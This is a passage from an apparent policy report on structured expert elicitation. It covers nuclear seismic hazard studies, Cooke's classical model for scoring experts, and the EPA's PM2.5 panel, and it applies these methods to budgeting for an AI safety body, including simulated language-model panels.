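Earthquakes were a serious problem at Peach Bottom according to the Livermore mean, but a minor one according to the EPRI mean. The medians were closer together at both plants, which suggests that much of the gap between the means came from the high end of the Livermore distributions, since a few very high values can raise a mean a lot without moving the median.

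Those high values came partly from one expert. Livermore had asked five experts how strongly the ground shakes at various distances from an earthquake, and the fifth chose a model that predicted much stronger shaking than the others' models did. His answers had the same one-fifth weight as everyone else's, but they dominated the mean at many sites. EPRI's analysts had chosen and weighted the ground-motion models themselves, so no individual expert could have the same effect on that part of their study. This is only part of the explanation, because the two studies also differed in how they questioned experts about where earthquakes start. EPRI used teams, while Livermore used individuals.

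A simple example shows how strong the effect can be. Four experts say that a damaging earthquake has a chance of 1 in 100,000 a year, and a fifth says 1 in 1,000, which is 100 in 100,000. There are three common ways to combine their answers:

Arithmetic mean: (1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 100) ÷ 5 = 20.8 in 100,000

Geometric mean: (1 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 100)^(1/5) ≈ 2.5 in 100,000

Median: 1 in 100,000

The fifth expert's estimate accounts for 96% of the arithmetic mean. If he had said 1 in 10,000 instead, the mean would have been 2.8 in 100,000. The other four could halve or double their estimates and hardly change it.

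The arithmetic mean is the right method if each of the five experts is equally likely to be correct. There would then be a one in five chance that the danger really is 100 in 100,000, and someone who lives near the plant should care about that. The median would be the same even if the fifth expert had said that the earthquake was certain. A formula for averaging cannot determine whether his view should be given a one in five chance of being correct. Livermore later questioned its experts again with a revised procedure, and its means fell much closer to EPRI's.

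### The committee's levels and roles

In early 1993 the NRC, the Department of Energy and EPRI set up the seven-member Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee to recommend a better procedure. Its chairman, Robert Budnitz, had served in Lewis's review group and on one of the NUREG-1150 panels. *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997) concluded that seismic hazard studies disagree mainly because of how organisers collect and combine judgments, and less because of the earth science. It did not try to decide which of the two studies was correct.

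The committee thought many problems came from confusion about the experts' roles, and it defined three. A proponent argues for one model, often their own. An evaluator considers all the models the evidence might support and judges how credible each is. An integrator combines the evaluations into one distribution and takes responsibility for it. The same person may take on different roles at different stages, but should always know which one applies. For example, a seismologist who has spent ten years on a model can explain it as a proponent in the morning, but as an evaluator that afternoon she has to say how likely it is that a rival's model is better.

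The integrator aims to represent the informed technical community, meaning everyone with the right training who knows the evidence on the specific question. Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues (1998), in *Use of Technical Expert Panels*, want the final distribution to show "the center, the body, and the range" of the views this community would hold if all its members took part. The panel is only a sample of that community, so panelists give their own judgments and then estimate how opinion is spread across the whole field.

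This makes agreement easier to reach. The committee asks experts to agree only that a distribution fairly represents the range of informed opinion. Experts who disagree about the science may be able to do that, even though they seldom accept the same model or even the same probabilities.

It also gives the integrator a way to deal with outliers. In one earlier study, an expert was certain that earthquakes of the highest intensity on the Mercalli scale would occur throughout the northeastern United States. On a panel of five, he would get a fifth of the weight. But if the panel agreed that only one specialist in a hundred would share his view, the integrator could give it a weight of 1%. In the example with five experts, this would lower the mean by a factor of ten:

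0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 100 ≈ 2 in 100,000

The 1% is itself a judgment, because nobody polls seismologists to measure it. The rule could also silence an expert who is right before his colleagues are. The committee tried to prevent this by counting experts as outliers only if they also fail to support their view with data or reasoning that the other experts find solid, but that still leaves the decision to the majority. The committee expected unequal weights to be rare because it hoped long discussions would leave all the evaluators equally well informed.

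The full procedure is expensive, so the committee described four levels of effort and recommended the highest only for complex and disputed questions.

| Level | Who makes the judgment | What other experts do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A small team of integrators | Nothing directly; the team relies on published work and its own experience |
| 2 | A small team of integrators | Answer the team's questions about their models and data |
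| 3 | A small team of integrators | Debate their models in front of the team at workshops |
| 4 | A panel of evaluators, with a facilitator who is also the integrator | Present their models to the panel, whose members give formal judgments and advise on how to combine them |

For most technical questions, Budnitz and colleagues considered a small team cheaper than a panel and usually better. They also recommended that independent reviewers follow a complex study while it is under way, because a late review may find mistakes in the procedure when there is no time to correct them.

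### Revisions, cost and the risk of false confidence

Federal rules require adequate treatment of uncertainty about earthquakes at a nuclear site, and the NRC built further guidance on the committee's report. The 2012 version focused on Levels 3 and 4, which the NRC treated as offering similar assurance, and the NRC updated the guidance again in 2018. The NRC, the Department of Energy and EPRI also stopped relying on rival studies. Between 2008 and 2011 they jointly conducted a Level 3 study of where earthquakes start in the central and eastern United States, which replaced the corresponding parts of both older studies.

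Studies at the two highest levels usually take several years and cost millions of dollars. The committee took about four years to write its guidance. The National Research Council's *Treatment of Uncertainty*, part of an independent review, expected that much, and perhaps most, of the work in any study that followed the guidance would go into handling uncertainty. One could reasonably object that the money would be better spent on new measurements of faults.

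A more serious objection is that an elaborate procedure can make weak evidence look strong. The committee wanted results that would stay stable for five to ten years unless important new evidence appeared. Stability is useful to an engineer designing a building, but a wrong answer can also be stable. Choosing experts carefully and handling their discussions skilfully can improve a study, as the National Research Council agreed, but neither can supply missing data.

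The earthquake study for Yucca Mountain in Nevada, the proposed site for storing the country's nuclear waste, was one of the most thorough of its kind. Six teams of three experts assessed the sources of earthquakes, and seven more experts assessed ground motion. Because the waste stays dangerous for so long, analysts extended the results to events expected once in 100 million years. This produced estimates of shaking at more than ten times the acceleration of gravity, and many scientists doubted that the rock there could transmit it. The experts had followed the procedure, but the calculation went far beyond anything they had data on. Their documented reasons still helped critics see where the extreme values came from.

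Real earthquakes provide few chances to check such work. In 2011 an earthquake in Virginia shook the North Anna nuclear plant harder than its designers had assumed, without causing serious damage. One such event cannot show whether Livermore or EPRI was more accurate about the rarest and strongest earthquakes.

### Using the nuclear procedure for a budget

Murray and colleagues cite the nuclear industry as a precedent for their use of expert panels and computer simulation to model the damage from AI. The same procedure could help estimate an AI safety body's costs, and its separation of roles would be the most useful part to copy. Experts who might gain from a larger budget can appear as proponents, explain what a test involves and answer questions, while evaluators with no stake in the result make the estimates. The Institute for Progress and the Federation of American Scientists could each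 defend their costing of the American centre before the same panel.

Outliers probably need different treatment in a budget than in a seismic study. If four experts say that one test costs £600,000 and a fifth says £60 million, the arithmetic mean is about £12.5 million. Seismologists who disagree this much are at least assessing the same site, but the fifth cost expert may have included a secure computing facility that the others assumed the government already had. The organisers should check this before they choose any weights, because the government can settle it by stating what the test must include.

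The idea of an informed technical community also works less well here. Seismology has many specialists outside any one panel, but far fewer people have tested leading AI models for a government, and many of them know each other or have worked for the same few organisations. An integrator would struggle to tell whether an unusual estimate represents the view of one expert in a hundred or one in ten.

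The nuclear panels estimated physical quantities, such as pressures and the strength of shaking, and the NRC did not ask them how much to spend on safety. The NRC also decided for itself how much risk was acceptable. Under the safety goals it adopted in 1986, a reactor accident should add no more than a thousandth to a nearby resident's existing risk of accidental death. Analysts could compare the panels' results with this limit, and the NRC had separate methods for weighing the costs and benefits of improvements. A government that has not said how much AI risk it will accept has no such limit to compare its panel's results with, however good the panel is.

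A budget panel's cost estimates are easier to check than the nuclear panels' estimates, but the full Level 4 procedure would be too expensive and slow for most AI safety bodies. A Level 4 study could use up a large part of the Australian institute's A$7.5 million a year, and the AI models would be obsolete before the study finished estimating the cost of testing them. A small team working at Level 2 could read the accounts of existing bodies, question people who have run tests, and report in time for the next budget.

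## Reactor accident panels scored on known answers

In the 1990s the NRC and the European Commission ran a joint study of reactor accidents that tested its experts with seed questions, which NUREG-1150 had not done.

Each commission had a computer program that estimated how far radioactive material would spread after a reactor released it, how much would settle on fields, how much would reach people through food, and how many people would fall ill. Programmers had supplied most of the uncertainty ranges for earlier versions, but the commissions wanted ranges from specialists. *Expert judgement for a probabilistic accident consequence uncertainty analysis* (Goossens, Harper and colleagues, 2000) describes eight panels with 68 experts and about 1,900 questions.

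The organisers asked only about measurable quantities. One program calculated a plume's width from a formula with two coefficients. Few experts could have estimated these directly, so the organisers asked how wide the plume would be at several distances and calculated the coefficients from the answers. A budget panel could treat the Institute for Progress's multiplier of 1.8 the same way, by asking what an agency spends on benefits, offices and equipment for each employee.

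The procedure largely followed NUREG-1150's, and the commissions likewise averaged the experts' answers with equal weights for the official results. Roger Cooke and Louis Goossens of Delft University of Technology also calculated the results under performance weighting, which gives more influence to experts who score better on seed questions.

### How the classical model scores an expert

Their calculation used Cooke's classical model, which *Procedures Guide for Structured Expert Judgment* (Cooke and Goossens, 1999) sets out in detail. For each question, an expert gives a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile, which divide the possible answers into four bins. If the expert is perfectly calibrated, in the long run 5% of the true answers will fall below the 5th percentile, 45% between the 5th and the 50th, 45% between the 50th and the 95th, and 5% above the 95th.

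The organisers count how many true answers fell into each bin. If *s* is the observed share in a bin and *p* the expected share, the mismatch over all four bins is:

I = Σ s × ln(s/p)

An empty bin adds nothing to the sum, and I is zero if the shares match exactly. Even a perfectly calibrated expert will have some mismatch by chance, and more when there are few questions. For such an expert and N seed questions, 2NI roughly follows a chi-square distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the probability that a variable with this distribution exceeds the 2NI of the expert being scored, which is the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would have done at least as badly.

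Suppose two experts each answer ten seeds. One has 1, 4, 4 and 1 true answers in the four bins:

I = 2 × 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.05) + 2 × 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45) ≈ 0.044

2NI ≈ 0.89, so the calibration score is about 0.83

This is the best possible score with ten seeds, because half an answer cannot fall into a bin. The other expert has 3, 2, 2 and 3:

I = 2 × 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.05) + 2 × 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.45) ≈ 0.751

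2NI ≈ 15.0, so the calibration score is about 0.002

Six of this expert's ten ranges missed the true value. A perfectly calibrated expert would do this badly about twice in a thousand tries, a probability of about 0.002. Analysts often treat 0.05 as the pass mark.

An expert could pass by giving very wide ranges. If all ten true answers fell inside the ranges, five above the expert's medians and five below, the calibration score would be 0.55. The model therefore adds an information score, which measures how much more concentrated an expert's distribution is than a flat one covering all the panel's answers plus a small margin. Suppose the question is how many days an agency took to fill a post, and the flat distribution runs from 0 to 100. The well-calibrated expert answers 20, 40 and 80 days and gets an information score of about 0.28. The overconfident one answers 30, 40 and 55 and gets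 about 0.97.

An expert's weight is the calibration score multiplied by the average information score. If the scores on the hiring question are typical of these two experts, the weights are:

0.83 × 0.28 ≈ 0.23

0.0018 × 0.97 ≈ 0.0017

The well-calibrated expert gets more than 99% of the total weight, even though the other expert is over three times as informative. In a typical panel, calibration scores differ by a factor of about 10,000 and information scores by no more than a factor of three, so calibration nearly always determines the weights.

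The model also gives no weight to experts whose calibration is below a cutoff. The analyst tries each possible cutoff and keeps the one at which the panel's combined distribution scores best on the seeds. Cooke designed the rule so that, over many questions, experts can expect the most weight if they state what they really believe.

### How the accident panels scored

The table shows the calibration scores for the seven subjects with usable seeds. An eighth panel, on cancer and other late effects, had seeds about survivors of the Hiroshima and Nagasaki bombs, but the answers were not due until 2001.

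| Subject | Experts scored | Seeds | Experts at 0.05 or above | Performance weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of the plume | 8 | 23 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| Settling in dry weather | 8 | 14 | 1 | 0.52 | 0.001 |
| Settling in rain | 7 | 19 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.001 |
| Uptake by farm animals | 7 | 8 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Movement through soil and plants | 4 | 31 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
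| Radiation dose inside the body | 6 | 55 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.11 |
| Early health effects | 7 | 15 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.07 |

Only 6 of the 47 sets of answers scored at least 0.05. The organisers had picked the experts for their reputation and publications, so reputation and publications are a poor guide to calibration. Cooke and Goossens attribute the low scores to the experts' unfamiliarity with stating uncertainty as probabilities, not to ignorance of the subject. The rows are not directly comparable, because the same fault is easier to detect with a longer test.

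A panel can score well even if all its members fail. All seven experts on early health effects scored 0.0001, but their equally weighted average scored 0.07. Averaging narrow ranges that lie in different places produces one wide range, which is more likely to contain the true value. However, the average was much vaguer than any individual's answer.

Performance weighting can make a panel's result depend on a single expert. For settling in dry weather, it gave all the weight to one expert, and when Cooke and Goossens repeated the calculation without him, the score fell from 0.52 to 0.05. For soil and plants, neither method worked. Without seeds, nobody would have known that this panel's answers were so unreliable. A later analysis of the seeds and answers found no better explanation than a small panel and bad luck.

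The cancer panel's results show why the spread of published estimates is no substitute for a range given by experts. Four existing sources put the number of fatal cancers caused by a high dose of radiation at between 5 and 12 per 100 people exposed. The panel's median was 10, but its 90% range was wider, from 3.5 to 28.5. The sources may have been closer together because they relied on much the same data. Likewise, the gap between the lowest and highest published costings of the American AI centre does not show how uncertain its cost is.

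### Do the weights work on new questions?

The comparison in the table is biased towards performance weighting, because Cooke and Goossens used the same seed questions to set the weights and to judge them.

The same problem affects the larger record in *TU Delft expert judgment data base* (Cooke and Goossens, 2008), which covers 45 panels on subjects from volcanoes to banking. In 27 of them, performance weights had a better combined score for calibration and information than either equal weights or the best single expert. In another 15, performance weighting selected the best expert. Equal weights came first in only one panel. But their calibration score was above 0.05 in 38 panels, so they were usually acceptable, if vague.

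Robert Clemen, a decision analyst at Duke University, challenged the method in *Comment on Cooke's classical method* (2008). He removed one seed at a time, set the weights using the others, and tested the result on the removed seed. Performance weights won in nine of the 14 studies he examined. If wins and losses were equally likely, they would win at least nine about one time in five. Lin and Cheng (2009), in *The reliability of aggregated probability judgments obtained through Cooke's classical model*, also removed one seed at a time and found that performance weights lost much of their advantage.

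Cooke replied that removing seed questions one at a time is unfair to performance weighting. Suppose an expert has 2, 4, 4 and 0 true answers in the four bins, which gives a calibration score of 0.30. If the test removes one of the two answers that fell below her range, her score rises to 0.71. She then has more than twice the influence on the question she got wrong. The effect is real, but it does not show that performance weighting would do best in a fairer test.

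In 2014 Justin Eggstaff, Thomas Mazzuchi and Shahram Sarkani tried every possible way of dividing the seeds into one set for choosing the weights and another for testing them. They found that performance weights did significantly better than equal weights. But many of their divisions left only a handful of seeds for choosing the weights, too few to tell good experts from bad.

Abigail Colson and Cooke's *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (2017) avoided this by always using 80% of the seeds to choose the weights. It examined 33 studies from 2006 to 2015. Performance weights had won in 32 of them when judged on the same seeds used to choose the weights, and they still won in 26 when judged on the seeds left out. If the methods were equally good, 26 or more wins would happen less than once in a thousand times.

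On the test seeds, performance weights had about 75% of the calibration score of equal weights but about twice the information. Colson and Cooke multiplied the two scores, which put performance weights ahead by a factor of about 1.5. Someone who cared only about calibration would have preferred equal weights. A finance ministry might reasonably want both calibration and information, because a range that is too wide makes it hold money in reserve that other programmes could use, while one that is too narrow leaves the safety body short of money.

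Collecting ranges improves predictions even without performance weights. Cooke and colleagues compared ways of making a single best guess, using a plain average of the experts' medians as the baseline. Averaging the experts' whole distributions with equal weights and taking the median of the result improved predictions by 29%. Using performance weights instead of equal ones improved them by 58%. Half of that gain came from asking for full ranges, which any panel can do.

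The need to check experts is better established than the best way to weight them. Colson and Cooke report in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* that fewer than a third of the individual experts in the same 33 studies were statistically accurate.

### Whether skill on seeds carries over

Expert panels estimate answers that nobody can yet observe. Good performance on held-out seed questions shows that an expert's skill extends to similar questions, but the target questions may be of a different kind.

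There is good evidence that differences in experts' scores are not just luck. In a 2021 version of their paper, Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers to each seed question among a panel's members, creating imaginary experts who were each a mixture of real ones. If the differences were just luck, the imaginary experts should have differed from each other as much as the real ones did. They differed far less, and the odds against this happening by chance were more than a million to one.

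However, an expert's skill depends on the subject. In one experiment, teachers at a technical college were better calibrated and more informative than their students on technical questions, but no better on general knowledge. Cooke and Goossens therefore advise against seed questions such as the population of a Polish city. Skill also depends on how far ahead the expert is predicting. Over six years, Dutch weather forecasters were much better calibrated for the next 12 hours than for later periods. An expert who can judge what a test cost last year may be overconfident about what it will cost in three years.

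A study of Dutch property investment came unusually close to a full test. Three portfolio managers and two risk analysts gave ranges for 16 seed questions about office rents in four cities, and for target questions about rents on the firm's own buildings. A year later the organisers collected the actual rents for 15 of the target questions. Over all 31 questions, performance weights scored 0.82 and equal weights scored 0.005. This is encouraging, but the 31 questions include the original seeds, and the seed and target questions were very similar.

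A panel on space debris had poor seeds. The experts had to estimate how many tracked fragments entered orbit in each year from 1961 to 1986. They assumed steady growth, but the numbers varied randomly, and knowing the subject helped little. A Dutch panel on flooding had well-chosen seeds, which compared predicted and measured water levels about two metres above normal. The target questions were about the same comparison for levels above three and a half metres.

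Experts can be very well calibrated and still add nothing to what past data already shows. A group of options traders scored 0.95 for calibration when estimating each evening where the Amsterdam stock index would open the next morning, but their predictions were no better than a simple average based on past movements. A budget panel might likewise give well-calibrated ranges that a clerk could have worked out from old accounts.

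### Structured panels on AI-enabled cyberattacks

Researchers have begun to use formal elicitation for AI risk, mostly without seed questions. They usually follow the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate), the modified Delphi method that the Great Barrier Reef study used. Experts answer privately before and after a discussion, and the organisers combine the second answers. The discussion is meant to clear up misunderstandings, and the experts need not agree.

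Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) tried this in a two-hour online workshop, described in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*. They asked experts how likely a criminal group was to develop and deploy malware successfully with the help of an AI model. The experts saw five hacking exercises, which had taken the fastest human teams between 7 minutes and five and a half hours, and assumed for each that it was the hardest one the model could solve.

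The organisers told everyone that the chance of success without AI was 25%, a figure from professional forecasters. The experts estimated the chance at 30–35% with the models of the time, and at 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest exercises. The increase is plausible, but there is little evidence for its size. Of 20 people invited, 7 finished, and the organisers excluded the answers of two experts who had misread the question. For each exercise, the experts had seven and a half minutes to give a first answer, five to discuss it and two and a half to revise it. The 25% figure may also have anchored their answers.

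The workshop included no seed questions, so nobody knows whether the experts at 40% or those at 65% deserve more trust. The organisers could have included some, for example by asking how many participants in an unpublished trial completed a similar exercise with a particular model.

Murray and colleagues later built the protocol into their full method for modelling AI risk, in which experts give a most likely value and a range. Other researchers still lack such estimates. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) calculated the harm that AI-assisted attacks might cause at different levels of capability. They chose illustrative success rates and numbers of attacks themselves, and say that a mature version should use IDEA panels and data on real incidents.

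### Language models as panellists

One response to the shortage of experts is to replace them with language models. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, gave one model five roles, such as malware analyst and compliance officer, and ran the simulated experts through a Delphi process. A Delphi process with people typically takes three to four months, but a simulated panel can easily be rerun whenever the evidence changes.

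To test accuracy, Lorenz and Fritz used three cybersecurity benchmarks on which other teams had already measured how often various AI agents succeed. They hid one result at a time and asked a simulated panel to estimate it from the rest. With OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, the estimates had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.98 with the true results, where 1 is perfect. The average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with errors of 12 to 20 points from guessing the average of the remaining agents' results.

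The task was fairly easy because the panel could see how similar agents had performed. When the researchers hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, the correlations fell to between −0.40 and 0.30, so the estimates depended on the models' extensive knowledge of particular AI systems. The models have probably read much less about what government evaluators spend, because little of that information is public.

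The simulated panels were much worse at stating their uncertainty. Their ranges contained the truth in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz warn against treating the ranges as calibrated intervals. Their poor coverage is a serious weakness if a ministry wants to use them to set a reserve.

Five simulated experts are also much less diverse than five people. In one exercise, the answers from different roles played by the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points on average before discussion and by 0.5 afterwards. When different models played the same role, their answers still differed by 4.4 points after discussion. Running one model under five job titles mostly repeats a single opinion, so an organiser who wants disagreement should use several models and keep the answers they give before discussion.

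Comparisons with human panels are harder to interpret, because the humans may be wrong. Lorenz and Fritz repeated the malware workshop and found that GPT-5.1 differed from one of the workshop's two human groups by 5 points on average, while the two human groups differed by 16.6 points. A simulated panel on the ice sheets' contribution to sea level gave a median for 2050 about half that of the human panel.

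The simulations did help find a badly worded question. In a ransomware study, the briefing said that 30% of victims pay and that those who pay lose $550,000. When asked about the size of a ransom, four of the five simulated experts on each panel started from $165,000, the product of the two figures, instead of $550,000. Clearer wording removed most of the gap between the simulated and human panels. A budget team could test its questionnaire on several models and correct such mistakes before paying any experts.

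### Seeds for a budget panel

Organisers could write seed questions from records that AI safety bodies already produce. Cooke and Goossens recommend at least ten for each field a panel covers, and prefer questions from the experts' own field to those from a neighbouring one. They consider predictions that can soon be checked better than facts about the past, though harder to find. The table includes possible questions of both kinds.

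| Target estimate | Possible seed | Source of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Number of staff | Technical staff who left a comparable body last year | Personnel records |
| Time to fill posts | Median days from advertisement to first day at work, for engineers hired last year | Recruitment records |
| Staff time for each test | Hours spent on the body's latest cyberattack evaluation | Timesheets |
| Computing | Cost of running a named set of tests on a named model | Invoices |
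| Outside contracts | Winning bid in a biology-testing tender that closes next month | Procurement office |
| Future prices | Price of an hour on a specified chip in eight weeks | Published price lists |

The experts must not already know the answers, which is hard to ensure in such a small field. Someone who worked on the latest evaluation may remember how many hours it took. The organisers could draw seed questions from several countries' bodies and excuse each expert from questions about a former employer, as long as everyone still answers enough questions. Using several bodies also prevents one event from deciding the results. If a hiring freeze delayed every appointment at one agency, ten questions about its hiring would test little more than whether the experts knew about the freeze.

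More seeds make the test much better at detecting overconfidence. Suppose an expert's 90% ranges contain the truth only 60% of the time, with hits and misses each split evenly between the two sides of the expert's medians. With ten seeds, the bins hold 2, 3, 3 and 2 answers, and the expert passes with a score of 0.10. With thirty seeds in the same proportions, the score is 0.0003. Ten seeds may therefore be enough to identify the worst judges, but twenty or thirty would be safer if the scores determine the weights.

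The ministry and the body should agree on the seeds, the scoring and the weighting rule before anyone sees an estimate. Cooke and Goossens consider this the best available basis for agreement, because even honest experts have "jobs, mortgages and professional reputations". To reject the result, a ministry that had accepted the rule would have to explain what was wrong with the rule, and could not merely object that the result was too expensive. A sensible rule would use equal weights if they score above 0.05 on the seeds, and performance weights only if equal weights fail or give a range too wide to be useful. The panel could publish both results either way.

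The Delft procedure lists the experts' names but publishes their answers separately, under numbers, so that a company's employee can speak freely. This anonymity makes it harder to check the answers for self-interest. The organisers could label each answer with a broad category, such as "company" or "government evaluator", although in a panel of eight even that may identify someone. Independent reviewers could see the full record in confidence.

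Most of the Delft studies took one to three person-months. The Institute for Progress allows $350,000 a year for a technical employee, so a study of that size would cost about $30,000 to $90,000 in staff time, or roughly 0.6% to 1.8% of the Australian institute's average yearly budget.

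## Air pollution and sea-level rise: expert judgment in environmental policy

The reactor panels' answers went into computer programs that few people outside the nuclear field ever used. In 2006 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) made a much more public use of expert judgment when it compared the costs and benefits of a national limit on air pollution. It questioned 12 experts, did not score them on seed questions and published their answers separately. A 2019 study of melting ice sheets instead combined the answers of 22 experts into one forecast, with weights based on their scores.

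### Why the agency asked experts

Fine particles, known as PM2.5, are less than 2.5 micrometres across, small enough to get deep into the lungs. They come from sources such as engines, power plants and fires. Preventing deaths from PM2.5 made up 85–95% of the monetary benefits in several EPA analyses of air regulation, according to the agency's *Expanded Expert Judgment Assessment of the Concentration-Response Relationship Between PM2.5 Exposure* (2006). An error in the estimated number of deaths would therefore distort the comparison of benefits and costs.

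Most of the evidence came from two studies that followed adults in cities with cleaner and dirtier air. The American Cancer Society study found that death rates were about 0.6% higher for each extra microgram of fine particles per cubic metre of air, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2% to 1.1%. A follow-up of the Harvard Six Cities study put the increase at about 1.5%. The confidence intervals account for chance, but not for possible errors in measuring people's exposure or for other features of dirty cities that may shorten lives.

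The National Research Council reviewed EPA's methods in 2002. According to EPA's interview protocol, the council's panel questioned the value of ranges based only on published confidence intervals. It recommended formal elicitation where data were limited or conflicting. *Particulate Matter* (2006), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, found that EPA had at least partly adopted about two-thirds of the council's recommendations.

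The consultancy Industrial Economics ran the elicitation with officials from the EPA and the White House budget office. It began with a pilot in 2003 and 2004 that used five experts from two National Academies committees. Their median estimates ranged from no effect to 0.7% fewer deaths for each microgram removed, and the average across the panel was 0.33%. The interviews felt rushed because the team wanted separate estimates for short-term and long-term exposure in one eight-hour day. The EPA's science advisers worried that five people were too few, and reviewers wanted the experts to have a chance to talk to each other.

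### Nomination by peers

For the full study, Industrial Economics let specialists choose most of the panel. It counted publications on air pollution and health over 60 years and asked the 32 leading authors to name ten experts each. It randomly divided these authors into four groups with different instructions. It asked one group, for example, to name the people who knew most about long-term exposure, and another to name those who had contributed most to understanding the biology. Twenty-five authors sent lists. The organisers invited the two people each group nominated most often, plus the most nominated of the rest. They stopped at nine partly because an agency that collects information from more than nine people needs clearance under the Paperwork Reduction Act.

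Most of the nine were epidemiologists, who study patterns of disease in populations. The agency asked the Health Effects Institute, a research organisation, for more names in order to add toxicologists and doctors. Industrial Economics contacted these people in random order until three had accepted. Eight people declined over the two rounds, most often because of the time involved.

This procedure made it hard for the agency to pick experts who would give it a convenient answer, but counting publications has its own bias. Eight of the 12 panelists were also among the 32 potential nominators, although nobody could nominate himself. The panel also included Douglas Dockery, lead author of the original Six Cities study, and Arden Pope, lead author of the main American Cancer Society study. They knew the evidence very well, but they were judging their own work. The nuclear earthquake committee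 would have called them both proponents and evaluators.

### A day of questions

Two interviewers, one a specialist in elicitation and the other in exposure to air pollution, questioned each expert for about eight hours. Their main question was by what percentage a permanent cut of one microgram per cubic metre in the national average concentration would change yearly deaths from all causes among American adults. Each expert gave a minimum, a maximum and five percentiles in between.

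The interviewers and experts spent almost half the day on evidence. The experts wrote possible sources of error on cards and sorted them by the direction and size of their effect on the main studies. The interviewers also asked about studies with contrary findings. When asking for numerical estimates, they tried to start with the extremes, because an expert who starts with a best guess tends to anchor on it and make the range too narrow. Some experts found this unnatural and started with the median anyway. A shared spreadsheet converted the experts' percentages into deaths, which they could compare with the toll from major diseases.

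In June 2006 the organisers showed the experts everyone's results without names and let them revise their own in private. Four did, but only one of them changed his percentiles.

### Twelve separate answers

The experts' median estimates ranged from 0.7% to 1.6% fewer deaths per microgram. Almost all gave ranges wider than the statistical margins of the most influential studies, so the elicitation captured some of the uncertainty that the National Research Council thought was missing. Ten of the 12 put the chance that fine particles cause premature deaths at 90% or more, while the other two put it at 70% and 35%.

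The medians are not all comparable. Five experts included in their estimates the possibility that particles do not cause deaths, while the other seven assumed that particles do and gave the probability of this separately. The expert who gave a 35% chance was one of these seven. Including his 65% chance of no effect lowers his median to zero, however large he thought the effect would be if it existed.

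The pilot report included a combined estimate, and several reviewers objected that an average might be a result no expert agreed with. The full report therefore gives only the individual distributions, as do the main findings of the later journal article, Roman and colleagues' *Expert Judgment Assessment of the Mortality Impact* (2008). As a compromise, one reviewer suggested running the benefits calculation separately for each expert and combining the results only at the end.

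### From a percentage to billions of dollars

The agency used the answers in its 2006 regulatory impact analysis of a new daily limit of 35 micrograms, down from 65. It first converted the percentages into numbers of deaths prevented. In a city where 10,000 adults die each year, an effect of 1% per microgram means that removing one microgram prevents about 100 deaths a year. The agency did this calculation for the whole country, using the air quality it expected in 2020 with and without the new limit.

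It then valued each death avoided at $5.5 million in 1999 dollars, based on studies of what people pay or accept for small changes in their risk of dying. It raised this to $6.6 million to allow for growth in incomes by 2020. Because some deaths would be avoided only years after the air improved, discounting at 3% a year reduced the total by about 9%. For the expert whose answers implied the fewest deaths avoided, the calculation is:

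1,200 deaths × $6.6m × 0.91 ≈ $7.2bn a year

Other benefits, such as fewer cases of bronchitis and clearer views, bring the total to about $9 billion. The agency estimated that meeting the limit would cost $5.4 billion.

| Source of the health effect | Deaths avoided in 2020 | Total benefits | Benefits minus costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest of the 12 experts | 1,200 | $9bn | $4bn |
| American Cancer Society study | 2,500 | $17bn | $12bn |
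| Highest of the 12 experts | 13,000 | $76bn | $71bn |

The experts' estimates of deaths avoided differed by a factor of 11, but the benefits exceeded the costs under every estimate. The new limit would have broken even by preventing about 600 deaths a year, half the lowest estimate.

That figure is an average, though, from the expert who gave a 35% chance that particles cause deaths. He was in effect predicting a 65% chance that the limit would prevent no deaths and a 35% chance that it would prevent about 3,400. By his judgment, the limit would probably cost more than it was worth, even though its expected benefits were higher than its costs.

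The table also shows the effect of one of the agency's own assumptions. In its main estimate, based on the American Cancer Society study, the agency assumed that particles cause no deaths below an annual average of 10 micrograms. Only one of the 12 experts included such a threshold, which is one reason most of their estimates were higher. The agency later dropped the assumption. EPA's *Summary of Expert Opinions on the Existence of a Threshold* (2010) lists the elicitation among its evidence, along with newer studies and a statement from the American Heart Association.

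### Who made the decision

The experts were asked only to estimate the health effect, not what preventing a death is worth or how clean the air should be. Doubling the value assigned to each death avoided would have raised the estimated benefits as much as doubling the experts' percentages, so the agency's choice of value mattered as much as the experts' estimates.

The comparison of costs and benefits did not set the limit either, because the Clean Air Act does not let the agency consider costs when it sets these standards, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 2001. The agency wrote the analysis to comply with a presidential order on major regulations. The final elicitation report is dated 21 September 2006, the day Stephen Johnson, the head of the agency, signed the new standards. The agency had reviewed more than 2,000 scientific studies before it published the standards that October (Esworthy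 and McCarthy, 2010, *The National Ambient Air Quality Standards (NAAQS) for Particulate Matter (PM)*).

Johnson tightened the daily limit but kept the annual one at 15 micrograms, although the agency's science advisers had recommended 13 to 14. The agency itself estimated that an annual limit of 14 would raise the benefits from $17 billion to about $30 billion and the costs from $5.4 billion to $7.9 billion. In 2009 a federal court told the agency to reconsider the annual limit, and in 2012 the agency lowered it to 12. A finance ministry that commissions an elicitation for an AI safety body should expect that the minister may choose a different budget from the one the panel's numbers seem to support, even if those numbers are sound and widely accepted.

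### Would other experts have answered differently?

The agency checked how much each person mattered by removing one expert at a time from a combined estimate of the benefits. None changed it by more than 8%. This sounds reassuring, but the arithmetic almost guarantees it. If one of 12 experts gives an estimate *x* times the panel's average, removing that expert changes the average by:

(1 − *x*) ÷ 11

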